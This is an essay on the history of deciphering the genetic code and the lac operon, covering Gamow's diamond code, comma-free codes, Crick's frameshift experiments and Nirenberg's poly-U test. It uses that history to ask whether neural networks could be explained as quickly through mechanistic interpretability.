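# How the genetic code and the lac operon were deciphered quickly, and whether neural networks could be too

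## The two biological problems and the argument drawn from them

The genetic code is the set of rules cells use to turn the order of chemical units in a gene into the order of amino acids in a protein. The lac operon is a group of neighbouring genes in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that the cell switches on together when it needs to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Biologists understood neither in 1950, but by 1961 they had a model of how the operon works, and by 1966 a complete table of the code.

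People build and run neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence, without knowing how they work inside. On the surface, this problem resembles the two biological ones. The argument by analogy is that because biologists solved those problems quickly, researchers might be able to explain neural networks in a similarly short time.

### DNA, proteins and the coding problem

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which twenty kinds are common. The chain folds into a particular shape, which determines what the protein can do. Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, such as splitting a sugar.

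DNA is also a chain, but a less varied one. Its backbone alternates sugar and phosphate groups, and each sugar carries one of four bases: adenine, guanine, thymine or cytosine (A, G, T and C). In the spring of 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick in Cambridge proposed that the molecule consists of two such chains wound around a common axis. Weak bonds between the bases hold the chains together, and only two pairings fit: A with T, and G with C.

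A few weeks later Watson and Crick (1953), in *Genetical Implications of the Structure of Deoxyribonucleic Acid*, described what this would mean for heredity. Each base determines its partner, so either chain can serve as a template for rebuilding the other, which would explain how a cell copies its genes. The backbone also allows any order of base pairs, so a long molecule can have an enormous number of different sequences. Watson and Crick thought it likely that the sequence is "the code which carries the genetical information". They called the scheme speculative because the X-ray evidence fitted their structure but did not yet prove it.

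Biologists of the period understood a gene as a stretch of DNA that specifies one protein. A mutation changes the base sequence by replacing, adding or removing a base. Geneticists relied mainly on mutations because they could learn what a gene did by seeing what a cell could no longer do when that gene was damaged.

To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene from DNA into messenger RNA, then builds the protein from this short-lived copy. RNA is a chemical relative of DNA that has the base uracil (U) in place of thymine. Nobody knew in 1953 that cells made proteins this way. Cobb (2017) recounts in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology* that Crick still had very little evidence to go on when he lectured on protein synthesis in London in September 1957. Some biologists doubted that DNA or RNA took part in making proteins at all, and messenger RNA was not discovered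 until the summer of 1960. But Crick had a way of posing the problem. He defined genetic information as "the determination of a sequence of units", and he supposed that the order of a protein's amino acids alone determines its folded shape. If that is right, a gene has only to specify the order, and biologists can study how it does so without considering the three-dimensional chemistry.

The remaining problem, called the coding problem, is how a sequence of four kinds of base determines a sequence of twenty kinds of amino acid. Part of the answer is arithmetic. One base can distinguish only four amino acids and two bases only 4 × 4 = 16, but three bases give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, which is more than enough. Crick went through this count in his Nobel lecture of December 1962, which Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?* reprints with notes. He used the word codon for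 a set of bases that codes for one amino acid. Codon now means a group of three RNA bases that specifies one amino acid or the end of a protein.

Counting cannot show whether the groups really are triplets, whether neighbouring groups share bases, where along the sequence a group begins, or which triplet goes with which amino acid. If each of the 64 triplets could stand for any one of the twenty amino acids or for none, there would be 21⁶⁴ possible tables, roughly 4 × 10⁸⁴, which is too many to test one by one. *1966: Genetic Code Cracked*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), dates the finished table to 1966. The table gives most amino acids more than one codon and has three codons that end the protein.

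### Bacteria and phages as working material

Most of the decisive experiments on both problems used *E. coli* or its viruses. According to Blount (2015), in *The unexhausted potential of E. coli*, biologists adopted the bacterium largely because it was convenient. Hardy, harmless strains that grow quickly on many different nutrients can be isolated from virtually any human, so teaching laboratories already kept *E. coli* when microbiologists in the early twentieth century wanted a standard organism. It is about a thousandth of a millimetre long. It can digest lactose because it lives mainly in the guts of mammals.

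Its genetics were convenient too, because some bacteria pass genes to others through conjugation, a kind of mating. François Jacob, who worked on the lactose problem at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained the benefit in his Nobel lecture, *Genetics of the Bacterial Cell* (1965). An experimenter could introduce a given gene into a whole population at a given time and watch what it did, without the complications of development and specialised tissues in higher organisms.

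Phages (short for bacteriophages) are viruses that infect bacteria. They are simpler than any cell and, as the review *A Century of Bacteriophages* points out, easy to produce and manipulate. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase radioactively labeled phage molecules to track where they went. They concluded that only the DNA entered the bacterium and that it was enough to start the production of new phages, which was strong evidence that genes consist of DNA. Biologists had also found, at the end of the 1940s, that two different phages infecting the same bacterium can produce hybrid offspring. Geneticists could use this exchange to combine several mutations in one gene. *Lessons from bacteriophages part 1* (Asija and Teschke, 2018) reports that Crick's group used a phage named T4 to study codons, and that Sydney Brenner's group used its relative T2 in identifying messenger RNA.

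### The lactose problem

The question about lactose predates the discovery of the double helix. In 1940 Jacques Monod, who was finishing a doctorate at the Sorbonne on how fast bacteria grow, fed them pairs of sugars. The culture grew in one steady phase on some mixtures, but on others it grew, stopped completely, and then grew again. Monod (1965), in *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions*, recalls taking the result to André Lwoff at the Pasteur Institute. Lwoff thought it might have to do with enzyme adaptation, which Monod had never heard of. Microbiologists had known since the end of the nineteenth century that bacteria produce certain enzymes only when the substance those enzymes act on is present, but they could not explain this adaptation.

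The main enzyme for lactose is β-galactosidase, which splits the sugar into glucose and galactose. According to the biochemistry textbook section *Prokaryotic DNA-Binding Proteins Bind Specifically to Regulatory Sites in Operons*, a cell has fewer than ten molecules of the enzyme when growing on glucose and several thousand when growing on lactose. On lactose, the enzyme accounts for 6.6% of all the protein the cell is making. The Harvard database entry *Number of β-galactosidase per uninduced lac+ cell* gives 10 to 20 molecules for a cell without lactose, which is still far below several thousand. Two other proteins appear along with the enzyme, including a permease that carries lactose into the cell.

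When Monod reviewed the literature in 1947, he could not say whether the sugar caused the cell to build new enzyme or converted an existing precursor into active enzyme. Nobody yet knew the structure of DNA or how cells make proteins. His group later used isotopic tracers to show that the cell builds new enzyme from amino acids.

After 1953 biologists had good reason to think that the base sequence of a gene determines the structure of its protein. The bacterium always has the gene for β-galactosidase, so the question became how the presence of lactose leads the bacterium to use it. In the model that Jacob and Monod had reached by 1961, a molecule called the repressor blocks the genes until a small molecule, the inducer, removes the block.

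The answer to the coding problem is a finite table that applies to all the genes in the cell, while the answer to the lactose problem is a description of a mechanism's parts and how each acts on the next. Researchers who study neural networks want both kinds of answer, since they ask what an internal state represents and how one state produces another.

### Neural networks and mechanistic interpretability

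An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it. Its basic element, loosely named a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the total. Under one common rule, which turns negative totals into zero, a neuron with two inputs x₁ and x₂ computes

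max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

The weights w and the constants b are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. Activations are the values that the neurons compute for a particular input, so they change with every input. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can have many billions of parameters. They take in text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produce new tokens one at a time.

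Training sets the network's weights, starting from random values. The network predicts the next token in a piece of text, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text. Nobody writes the procedures that the network learns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

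Most language models have a design called the transformer, a stack of layers that keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the work of layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ).

Here h_ℓ is the set of lists after the layer acts. The attention term (Attn) moves information between tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a group of neurons that processes each token separately. Its input, h′_ℓ, is the old lists plus the output of attention. Since each layer only adds to the lists, the final state is a sum of contributions from identifiable components, and a researcher can ask what any one of them contributed.

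Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by the computations its parts carry out. With access to the model, they can read and change every weight and activation, which no biologist can do with a cell. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals, not just its inputs and outputs, and supports causal claims by intervention, for instance by switching a component off and measuring the effect.

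*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as one main approach. Researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. The paper defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. This definition does not specify how much of a network someone has to explain in order to meet it.

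Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a particular pattern of activations across many neurons, called a direction. One proposed explanation for the neurons' mixed responses is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

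Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. The model might have memorised the answer, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then used that to get Austin. The researchers built a more readable substitute for the model out of 30 million features and traced a path in it from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They also found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the output changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step for that one prompt. The same method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

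*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a recent split among researchers between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. The analogy with the genetic code fits the ambitious aim, since biologists had the whole codon table in 1966 rather than a few useful codons.

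### The argument in four premises

Interpretability researchers often compare their field with biology. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, recommend an empirical approach closer to biology or neuroscience than to ordinary machine learning, and Lindsey and colleagues liken features to cells while warning against taking this too literally. Those comparisons concern method and difficulty. The argument from the code and the operon asks more of the analogy, because it is about time. It has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

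1. Biologists solved the two problems fast. At a conference in 1966 the Columbia biologist Geoffrey Zubay called the pace of work on the code "miraculously fast", a remark that the US National Library of Medicine records in *Translating the Code of Life and the Nobel Prize, 1962-1968*.
2. They were fast because of identifiable properties of the problems and of the means for studying them. Candidates include a small stock of discrete units and experiments that could rule out whole classes of explanation.
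3. Trained neural networks share those properties.
4. So researchers may come to understand neural networks within years.

The sections on the form of the code, the reading of the 64 codons and the lac operon give the history needed for the first premise. "What counts as deciphered" then tests that premise by examining when each effort began and ended, which matters a good deal because Monod's growth curves date from 1940. "Why these problems were solved quickly" covers the second premise. Two sections test the third, one on whether networks have discrete units like bases, codons and genes, and the other on whether an experiment on a network can settle how it works. "From two fast cases to a forecast for interpretability" covers the fourth.

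## The form of the code: failed theories and the frameshift experiment

The first people to work on the coding problem tried to solve it on paper. In the mid-1950s nobody could read the order of bases in a piece of DNA. Biologists had a few amino acid sequences, including the full sequence of insulin, and they knew that 4 bases could form 64 different triplets, more than enough for 20 amino acids. Theorists hoped to find a scheme that would explain why there are twenty amino acids, and then use it to work out the code table.

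### Gamow's diamonds and the overlapping codes

George Gamow, a cosmologist known for his work on the Big Bang, read about the double helix in June 1953 and wrote to Watson and Crick. According to *The Roots of Bioinformatics* (Searls, 2010), his letter treated the DNA of a chromosome as a long number written in base four. Biologists had no agreed list of amino acids at the time. Crick recalls in *On the Genetic Code* (1963), his published Nobel lecture, that he and Watson drew up the list of twenty that summer because Gamow had asked.

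To solve the coding problem, Gamow supposed that the double helix has diamond-shaped holes along its surface, with a base at each corner, and that each kind of amino acid fits into one kind of hole. Two of the four bases form a pair, so one determines the other, and three bases are enough to specify a hole. If the diamond's orientation doesn't matter, there are two possible pairs (A with T, or G with C). The other two corners can hold ten combinations of bases, four with identical bases and six with different ones, which makes 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of hole. Brenner recalls in *Overlapping triplet code*, an interview recorded in 1994, that people thought they had reached the "magic number".

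Neighbouring holes shared bases, so in a stretch of DNA that runs ABCD, the first amino acid would depend on ABC and the second on BCD. This is called an overlapping code. It restricts which amino acids can stand next to each other, because each triplet fixes the first two bases of the next.

Crick soon showed that Gamow's assignment of amino acids to holes could not produce the protein sequences chemists had found. But a theorist could keep the overlap and assign the triplets differently, and there were far too many assignments to try. In the next part of the interview, Web of Stories' *Overlapping triplet code*, Brenner cites a computer specialist's estimate that eliminating them all would have required a machine about a million times more powerful than any then available, running since the last days of Rome.

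Brenner found a way to test all overlapping triplet codes without searching through the possible assignments. In any such code, four bases determine two successive amino acids. There are 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four bases but 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs of amino acids, so at least 144 pairs could never occur in any protein, whatever the assignment. In 1954 too few protein sequences were known to show that all 400 pairs occur, so Brenner could only argue statistically that the known pairs did not look like a sample from a set of at most 256.

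By 1957 Brenner had proved that no overlapping triplet code could work. Project Biodiversify's *Dr. Sydney Brenner* (2020) outlines the logic. In such a code, with four bases A, B, C and D, the triplet ABC can only be followed by BCA, BCB, BCC or BCD, and likewise only four triplets can come before it. An amino acid with a single triplet can therefore have at most four different neighbours on each side. If chemists have found, say, thirteen different amino acids immediately after glycine, glycine must have at least four triplets. Brenner worked out the minimum for every amino acid from the known sequences, and the total was more than the 64 possible triplets.

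The proof ruled out the whole class of codes without testing a single assignment. It assumed that all organisms use the same code, as Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961) noted in *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*. They also cited newer evidence that did not depend on this assumption. In an overlapping triplet code, a change to one base should in general alter three adjacent amino acids. Two laboratories had altered the RNA of tobacco mosaic virus with nitrous acid and usually found one amino acid changed in the virus's protein. In the rarer cases with two changes, the altered amino acids were not next to each other. The abnormal human haemoglobins that chemists had studied in detail also each differed from the normal protein by a single amino acid.

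### The comma-free code

If triplets do not overlap, something must determine where each one begins. The backbone of DNA is regular and carries no marks between groups of bases. The sequence ABCABCABC can be read as ABC ABC ABC starting from the first base, BCA BCA from the second, or CAB CAB from the third. These are the three possible reading frames.

Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956), in *Comma-less Codes*, addressed this problem in a note for the RNA Tie Club, an informal group through which Gamow, Crick and others exchanged ideas about coding. They saw two possible solutions. The cell might add the amino acids in order from one end, so that the starting point determines every triplet after it. Or the code might prevent misreading because only some triplets stand for an amino acid ("sense"), and reading in the wrong frame produces only triplets that don't ("nonsense"). They had no evidence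 for or against a fixed starting point, and they developed the second idea.

They required that any order of amino acids be possible and that no sequence make sense in a wrong frame. How many triplets can then have a meaning?

Start with all 64. The four repeats AAA, BBB, CCC and DDD have to go, because two such amino acids in a row would give AAAAAA, where a reader one base late still finds AAA. The 60 triplets left over fall into sets of three that are rotations of one another, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. Only one member of each set can make sense. If ABC does, then the same amino acid twice gives ABCABC, which contains BCA and CAB in the wrong frames, so those two must be nonsense. Hence

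(64 − 4) / 3 = 20.

This is only an upper limit, so they still had to show that some code reaches it. In one of their solutions, the bases are numbered 1 to 4, and a triplet has a meaning only if its middle number is larger than the first and at least as large as the third. A middle 2 allows two triplets, a middle 3 allows six and a middle 4 allows twelve, which makes twenty. If 121 and 342 are side by side, for example, the misreadings across the join are 213 and 134. Both are nonsense, because the middle number is smaller than the first in 213 and smaller than the third in 134. The misreadings are nonsense for any two triplets from the list.

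The mathematics of comma-free codes is right, but according to Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong*, the real code is not among the 288 possible ones. *Genetic Code and Number Theory* (2009) notes that a 1961 experiment with artificial RNA showed that UUU stands for the amino acid phenylalanine, but UUU cannot have a meaning in any comma-free code.

The premise was wrong. Cells do use a fixed starting point, a possibility that Crick, Griffith and Orgel had named and put aside, so the code does not have to rule out readings in the wrong frame. Without that requirement, nothing limits the number of meaningful triplets to twenty. The match with the number of amino acids was a coincidence. There was already reason to suspect this in 1956, because Gamow had also arrived at exactly twenty, from assumptions about holes and symmetry that had nothing to do with reading frames. The two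 schemes could not both be true, so at least one of them had produced the right number by luck.

Crick and colleagues made only modest claims for the idea. They opened the note with a warning from Francis Bacon about the limits of argument, and ended it by saying that the result might conceivably have some biological importance but "in any case it makes a nice problem". Others found the idea more attractive. Hayes (2004), in *Ode to the Code*, quotes the mathematician Solomon Golomb, who took part in the theorising, describing the method of those years: "How would Nature have done it, if she were as clever as I?"

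*‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered* (Stegmann, 2015) catalogues well over a dozen coding schemes proposed between 1953 and 1958, with units of two, three, four or six bases. All of them turned out to be false, but Brenner's proof came out of this work.

### Crick's adaptors and why the table could not be deduced

One theoretical proposal of the period survived. In January 1955 Crick sent the RNA Tie Club a note, *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis*, that questioned whether amino acids touch the DNA or RNA template at all. As the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957* explains, small molecules of a second type of RNA would capture amino acids and carry them to the growing protein. Crick called these carriers adaptors and predicted that each of the twenty amino acids would have its own, along with enzymes to attach it to them. Biochemists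 found the adaptors, now called transfer RNA, shortly afterwards. Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, considers this case exceptional because hypotheses about complex biological systems have mostly failed to predict how those systems work.

The adaptor affects whether the code can be deduced. In a scheme like Gamow's, which has no adaptor, an amino acid belongs to a triplet because it fits the hole that triplet makes, so a chemist who knew the shapes well enough could in principle work out the table. Stegmann points out that a triplet in such a scheme could take a different amino acid only by becoming a different chemical structure.

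With an adaptor in between, the codon and the amino acid don't have to fit each other. One part of the transfer RNA pairs with the codon, and an enzyme attaches the amino acid to another part. If the transfer RNA for a codon came to carry a different amino acid, the codon would then code for that amino acid, with no change in its own chemistry. In this sense the table is arbitrary, like the assignment of dots and dashes to letters in Morse code. Nobody could work out from the structures of UUU and phenylalanine that they go together.

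In his lecture of December 1962, Crick said that the grouping of codons might be the result of "a series of historical accidents" from an early stage of evolution. If so, he concluded, it made little sense to guess codons, and biologists would have to prove each one independently. He later argued that the code could be a "frozen accident". A change to the table would alter nearly every protein in the cell, which would almost always kill the cell, so an assignment that arose by chance could hardly change later.

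The code is arbitrary but not random. Codons for the same amino acid tend to sit together in the table, and all the codons with U in the middle stand for water-repellent amino acids, so a one-base error often does little harm. Hayes reports that Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst generated a million alternative codes by shuffling the amino acids among the existing groups of codons. When they accounted for some errors being more common than others, only one of the million was better than the natural code at preserving an amino acid's affinity for water after an error. By other standards the natural code looks ordinary. In an earlier test, 56% of 10,000 shuffled codes were better at preserving electric charge.

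Direct chemical attraction between amino acids and their triplets may also have shaped part of the code. The review *The Genetic Code and RNA-Amino Acid Affinities* examined RNA sites that bind eight of the amino acids and found 12 of 48 possible associations between an amino acid and its triplets. It concludes that most triplets may have entered the code some other way. Neither finding would have let a theorist in 1955 work out the table. A preference for codes that tolerate errors is compatible with a very large number of possible codes.

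### Testing a gene by whether a virus grows

Geneticists could investigate the general form of the code, as distinct from its table, without reading any bases. Crick, Leslie Barnett, Brenner and Richard Watts-Tobin did so in Cambridge in 1961, and Crick did many of the experiments himself.

They used a region of the phage T4 called rII, which Seymour Benzer had developed into an unusually sensitive system. It contains two neighbouring genes, A and B. Normal T4 grows on both strain B and strain K of *E. coli*. A phage that has lost the function of either gene still grows on strain B but not on strain K. The experimenter can raise a mutant on strain B, spread it on strain K, and look for plaques, the clear spots where phages have killed the bacteria. A plaque on strain K means that both genes work.

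The test can also detect very rare events. According to Losick (2025), in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology*, the ability of rII mutants to form plaques on strain K falls by a factor of more than a hundred million, so one phage with a repaired gene will show up among an enormous number of defective ones. By crossing phages, the group could also combine two or three mutations that lay very close together in the same gene.

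The first mutant in the series, FC0, was a phage with a damaged B gene. It was made with proflavin, one of a family of dyes called acridines, and a mutant made with another kind of chemical might have been useless for the experiment. The group had already argued that acridines add or remove bases, while other mutagens replace one base with another. Their main reason was that acridines did more severe damage. Replacing a base often leaves a gene partly working, and about half the mutants made with one common class of mutagen were "leaky" in this way. Only a handful of the 126 mutants made with acridine yellow were leaky.

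### Plus and minus mutants

The group then looked for descendants of FC0 that could grow on strain K again. In one or possibly two cases, the original mutation may have reversed. In at least 18 others, the phage still had the FC0 mutation but had gained a second one nearby, called a suppressor. When the researchers separated the suppressor from FC0, they found that it also destroyed the gene's function on its own, although the two mutations together at least partly restored it.

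They repeated the procedure on the suppressors, and then on the suppressors of those, which gave them a family of about eighty mutants in a limited region at one end of the B gene. They labelled FC0 "plus", its suppressors "minus", the suppressors of those "plus", and so on.

They explained this by proposing that the cell reads the gene in groups of equal size from a fixed starting point. Suppose, for example, that the groups are triplets, the correct message is ABC repeated, and X is an added base.

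| Change to the gene | How the sequence divides into triplets |
|---|---|
| None | ABC ABC ABC ABC ABC ABC ABC |
| One base added | ABC AXB CAB CAB CAB CAB CAB C |
| One added, one removed further on | ABC AXB CAB CAB ABC ABC ABC |
| Two added | ABC AXB CAX BCA BCA BCA BCA BC |
| Three added | ABC AXB CAX BCA XBC ABC ABC ABC |

A single added base, now called a frameshift mutation, puts every later triplet out of frame, so nearly the whole protein is wrong. Removing a base further on restores the reading frame, so only the stretch between the two mutations stays wrong. The gene can then work if the protein tolerates some wrong amino acids there.

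The protein could tolerate changes in the region where the FC mutations lie. An earlier experiment had shown that the B gene keeps a considerable part of its function even when a deletion called 1589 removes that entire region. The group called this "a very fortunate situation", because in an essential part of the protein most of the combinations would have failed for reasons unrelated to the reading frame.

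The theory predicted that two pluses or two minuses, combinations nobody had yet tested, would leave the frame shifted and the gene not working. The group built 14 such pairs, ten of two pluses and four of two minuses, and none grew on K.

Pairs of a plus and a minus were less simple. The stretch between the two mutations is out of frame, in a direction that depends on which mutation comes first. Each direction produces different wrong triplets, some of which might be unacceptable, for instance because they end the protein. The researchers inferred from the positions of the suppressors they had already found that one direction of shift was harmless throughout the region, while the other failed if it crossed certain places. From this they predicted that 19 of 28 mixed pairs would work and 9 would not, and all 28 predictions were correct.

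### Putting three mutations together

None of this shows that a codon has three bases, because a plus and a minus cancel each other whatever the codon's size. Crick and colleagues said that codons of five bases would have given the same results. They defined plus as a shift of *m* bases and minus as a shift of *m* in the other direction, without assuming that *m* was one. Only the remainder after dividing the shift by the codon size *n* mattered, because a shift by a whole codon leaves the frame intact.

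Three pluses in one gene shift the frame by 3*m*. The gene can recover only if 3*m* is a multiple of *n*. But *m* cannot be a multiple of *n*, or a single plus would have left the frame intact. Both conditions hold only if *n* is a multiple of 3. With *n* = 4, for example, 3*m* is a multiple of 4 only when *m* is too.

The group made six triple mutants, five with three pluses and one with three minuses, and the gene worked in all six. One triple combined FC0, FC40 and FC38, each classed as a plus because it restored the gene's function when paired with the minus mutant FC9. Phage carrying only one or two of these three mutations could not grow on K, but phage carrying all three in the same gene could. By December 1962 Crick could also report that six pluses together restored function, while four or five did not.

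The experiment could not distinguish codons of three bases from codons of six. If codons had six bases and each mutation added or removed two, the triple mutants and the combination of six mutations would have given the same results. Crick's group thought this unlikely, because acridines and another mutagen, hydrazine, would usually have to change an even number of bases. But nobody knew in detail how these chemicals acted, so the 1961 paper called six "less likely", and Crick still mentioned six and nine as possibilities a year later.

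A separate test supported the idea that reading begins at a fixed point. Normally, damage to the A gene does not stop the B gene from working. Deletion 1589 removes the end of A and the beginning of B, and the researchers reasoned that it must also remove whatever separates the two, leaving one long gene. If so, a frameshift in what remains of A should carry through into B. With 1589 present, either of two acridine-type mutations in A abolished the function of B, and adding a suppressor to one of them restored it. These results are hard to explain unless the reading runs continuously from one end.

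The group also concluded from the size of the region that most amino acids probably have several codons, a property called degeneracy. If only 20 of the 64 triplets stood for amino acids, a randomly shifted reading would soon run into one of the other 44. The chance of getting through even ten triplets would be (20/64)¹⁰, about one in 110,000. Yet the suppressors covered perhaps a quarter of the gene, which the group thought might specify about 200 amino acids. A strict comma-free code fits these results even less well, because every triplet in a shifted frame would be nonsense and a plus and a minus could hardly rescue each other.

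Degeneracy also removed an old difficulty. The proportions of the four bases vary greatly between microorganisms, while the amino acid composition of their proteins varies only moderately. This would be very puzzling if each amino acid had only one codon, but if an amino acid can have several, two organisms can make similar proteins from different codons.

### What later sequencing showed

Textbooks usually present the triples as the proof that the code is triplet, because three added bases make one extra codon and restore the reading frame. Nobody could check this against the DNA in 1961, since sequencing methods were more than a decade away. By 1987 Larry Gold and his colleagues had sequenced several of the mutants, and Losick has now examined what their results mean for the argument.

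The surprise is FC1, a minus mutant and the first member of the triple FC1 + FC21 + FC23. It is not missing a base. It has two extra ones, A and C. FC21 and FC23 are each missing a single base, as expected. The triple therefore adds up to

+2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

Taken alone, the only triple made of minuses is no evidence that the code is triplet. It leaves the gene with its original number of bases, so after the last of the three mutations the reading is back in frame whatever the codon size. The triple would have worked equally well with codons of four or five bases.

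Crick's group was nonetheless right, and the evidence was in the same paper, among the pairs. FC1 restored the gene when combined with the plus mutant FC38. Sequencing showed that FC38 has one extra base, a T. This pair adds up to

+2 + 1 = +3.

Three extra bases restored the frame, which cannot happen if codons have four or five bases. It cannot happen with six either, so now that the sequences are known, this one pair also settles the question the 1961 experiments left open.

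The same arithmetic explains why FC1 was taken for a minus. In a triplet code, two extra bases shift the frame the same way as one missing base, because the difference between them is three bases, a whole codon. In a four-base code, FC1 would not have cancelled a mutant with one extra base. Crick reported that pair tests had sorted every mutant into one of two classes. This is expected if codons have three bases, since there are then only two ways to be out of frame.

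The sequence of FC0, which belongs to all five of the other triples, is still unknown. Gold's group did not sequence it, and Losick reports that efforts to track down the mutant have so far failed. Losick raises the possibility that FC0 is a deletion of two bases, since acridines are known to cause changes of more than one. If its partners each add one base, those triples would also come to −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, and the table of triples would contain no independent evidence for codons of three. If FC0 has one extra base, as the textbooks assume, they come to +3 and the usual argument is sound.

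### How decisive the experiment was

Brenner later called the explanation "a real 'house of cards' theory". One had to accept the pluses and minuses, the places that a shifted reading could not cross, and the triplets together, because if any part was wrong, the rest failed too.

That seems a fair description of the logic, though the structure was sturdier than the phrase suggests. In the simple version of the story, FC1 was a missing base. That was wrong, but the conclusion survived because the group had reasoned about shifts of the frame, left the number of bases open, and tested many combinations that bore on each other. A mistake about one mutant could weaken one triple without affecting the 14 failures among like pairs or the 28 correct predictions for mixed pairs.

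The experiment is often cited as a model of what John Platt called strong inference, which means listing rival hypotheses and running experiments that exclude some of them. The experiment did exclude rivals, but no single cross did so by itself. The triple mutants count against a four-base code only if one already accepts that acridines add and remove bases, that the mutants fall into two classes, and that the protein tolerates errors in this region. The paper also reported no direct evidence that the B gene produces a protein.

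Crick said in 1962 that final proof would have to come from proteins. Two mutations of opposite sign should change the whole run of amino acids between them, whereas on the older view of mutation they would cause two isolated changes. The 1961 paper had suggested looking at T4's lysozyme, an enzyme that George Streisinger was already studying. By 1966 Streisinger, Okada and colleagues stated as established, in *Frameshift Mutations and the Genetic Code*, that the cell translates the message three bases at a time from a defined point, citing the 1961 experiments and a study published that year.

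Plaques on a bacterial plate could show how the message divides into codons, but not which amino acid each codon stands for. To learn that, somebody had to supply a known sequence and identify the protein it produced. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei had just done this with RNA made entirely of uracil. Crick and colleagues discussed the result at the end of their paper and thought that the code "may well be solved within a year", though it took about five years.

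## Reading the 64 codons, 1961 to 1966

To fill in the table, biochemists added artificial RNA to broken cells and identified the resulting protein. In 1961 nobody could make a long RNA molecule with several kinds of base in a chosen order, and biochemists spent much of the next five years finding ways around this.

### The cell-free system

In 1959 Marshall Nirenberg, a biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted to know whether DNA or RNA directs protein synthesis. He did not set out to decipher the code. He planned to use a cell-free system, an extract of broken cells that still makes protein in a test tube. Paul Zamecnik and his colleagues had already developed such extracts, but Nirenberg had no experience with protein synthesis. When he described the plan to Bruce Ames, a colleague he admired, Ames called it suicidal.

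To make the extract used in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (1961), Nirenberg and Matthaei ground up *E. coli*, spun out the debris in a centrifuge and kept the liquid. It contained enzymes, transfer RNA and ribosomes, the particles on which cells assemble proteins. They added a source of chemical energy, some salts and the amino acids, one of them radioactively labelled. After the reaction they added trichloroacetic acid, which turns most proteins solid but leaves free amino acids dissolved. If the washed solid was radioactive, the extract had built the labelled amino acid into protein.

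In his memoir *Deciphering the genetic code* (2004), Nirenberg credits three "trivial technical advances" with a tremendous effect on the work. First, he found a way to freeze and thaw the bacterial extract with little loss of activity, so one batch would serve for many experiments. Second, he stopped the bacterium's own messenger RNA from keeping the extract making protein, which had hidden the effect of any RNA he added. He incubated the extract for about 40 minutes with an enzyme that destroys DNA, so it could make no new messenger RNA, and protein synthesis almost stopped until he added RNA. Third, he washed the solid protein on a fine filter instead of repeatedly spinning and resuspending it. With all three, the laboratory could do in one day what had taken eight to ten.

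RNA from ribosomes stimulated the extract to make protein, but DNA did not. RNA from tobacco mosaic virus worked far better, so Nirenberg went to Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat's laboratory in Berkeley to identify the protein it produced. According to Ruth Harris's interviews in *Synthetic RNA and the Poly-U Experiments, 1959-1961*, the collaborators announced that it was the virus's coat protein, then discovered they were wrong and published a retraction. Natural RNA messages were long and their sequences were unknown at the time, so their protein products were hard to identify and revealed little about individual codons. RNA with only one kind of base avoided both problems.

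### Poly-U

Colleagues at NIH had made such RNA for other purposes, and one of these RNAs was poly-U, a chain containing only uracil. Nirenberg wrote instructions for testing poly-U before he left for Berkeley. Heinrich Matthaei, a plant physiologist who had joined him in 1960, prepared twenty mixtures. Each contained all twenty amino acids, with a different one radioactive in each mixture. If poly-U coded for a single amino acid, only one mixture would yield radioactive protein.

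*Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*, by Sharrer, dates Matthaei's test to 27 May 1961. Only the mixture with radioactive phenylalanine responded. In the published measurements, poly-U raised the phenylalanine count from 44 to 39,800 per minute per milligram of protein. Poly-A, poly-C and a random chain of A and U left it near 50.

The paper reports the results for seventeen other amino acids in groups. One group of eleven rose from 276 to 899, so the response was not perfectly specific, although the increase was tiny next to phenylalanine's. Misreading probably accounts for some of it. In his Nobel lecture, *The genetic code*, Nirenberg (1968) mentions that an extract working inaccurately may sometimes read UUU as isoleucine or leucine, both of which were in that group.

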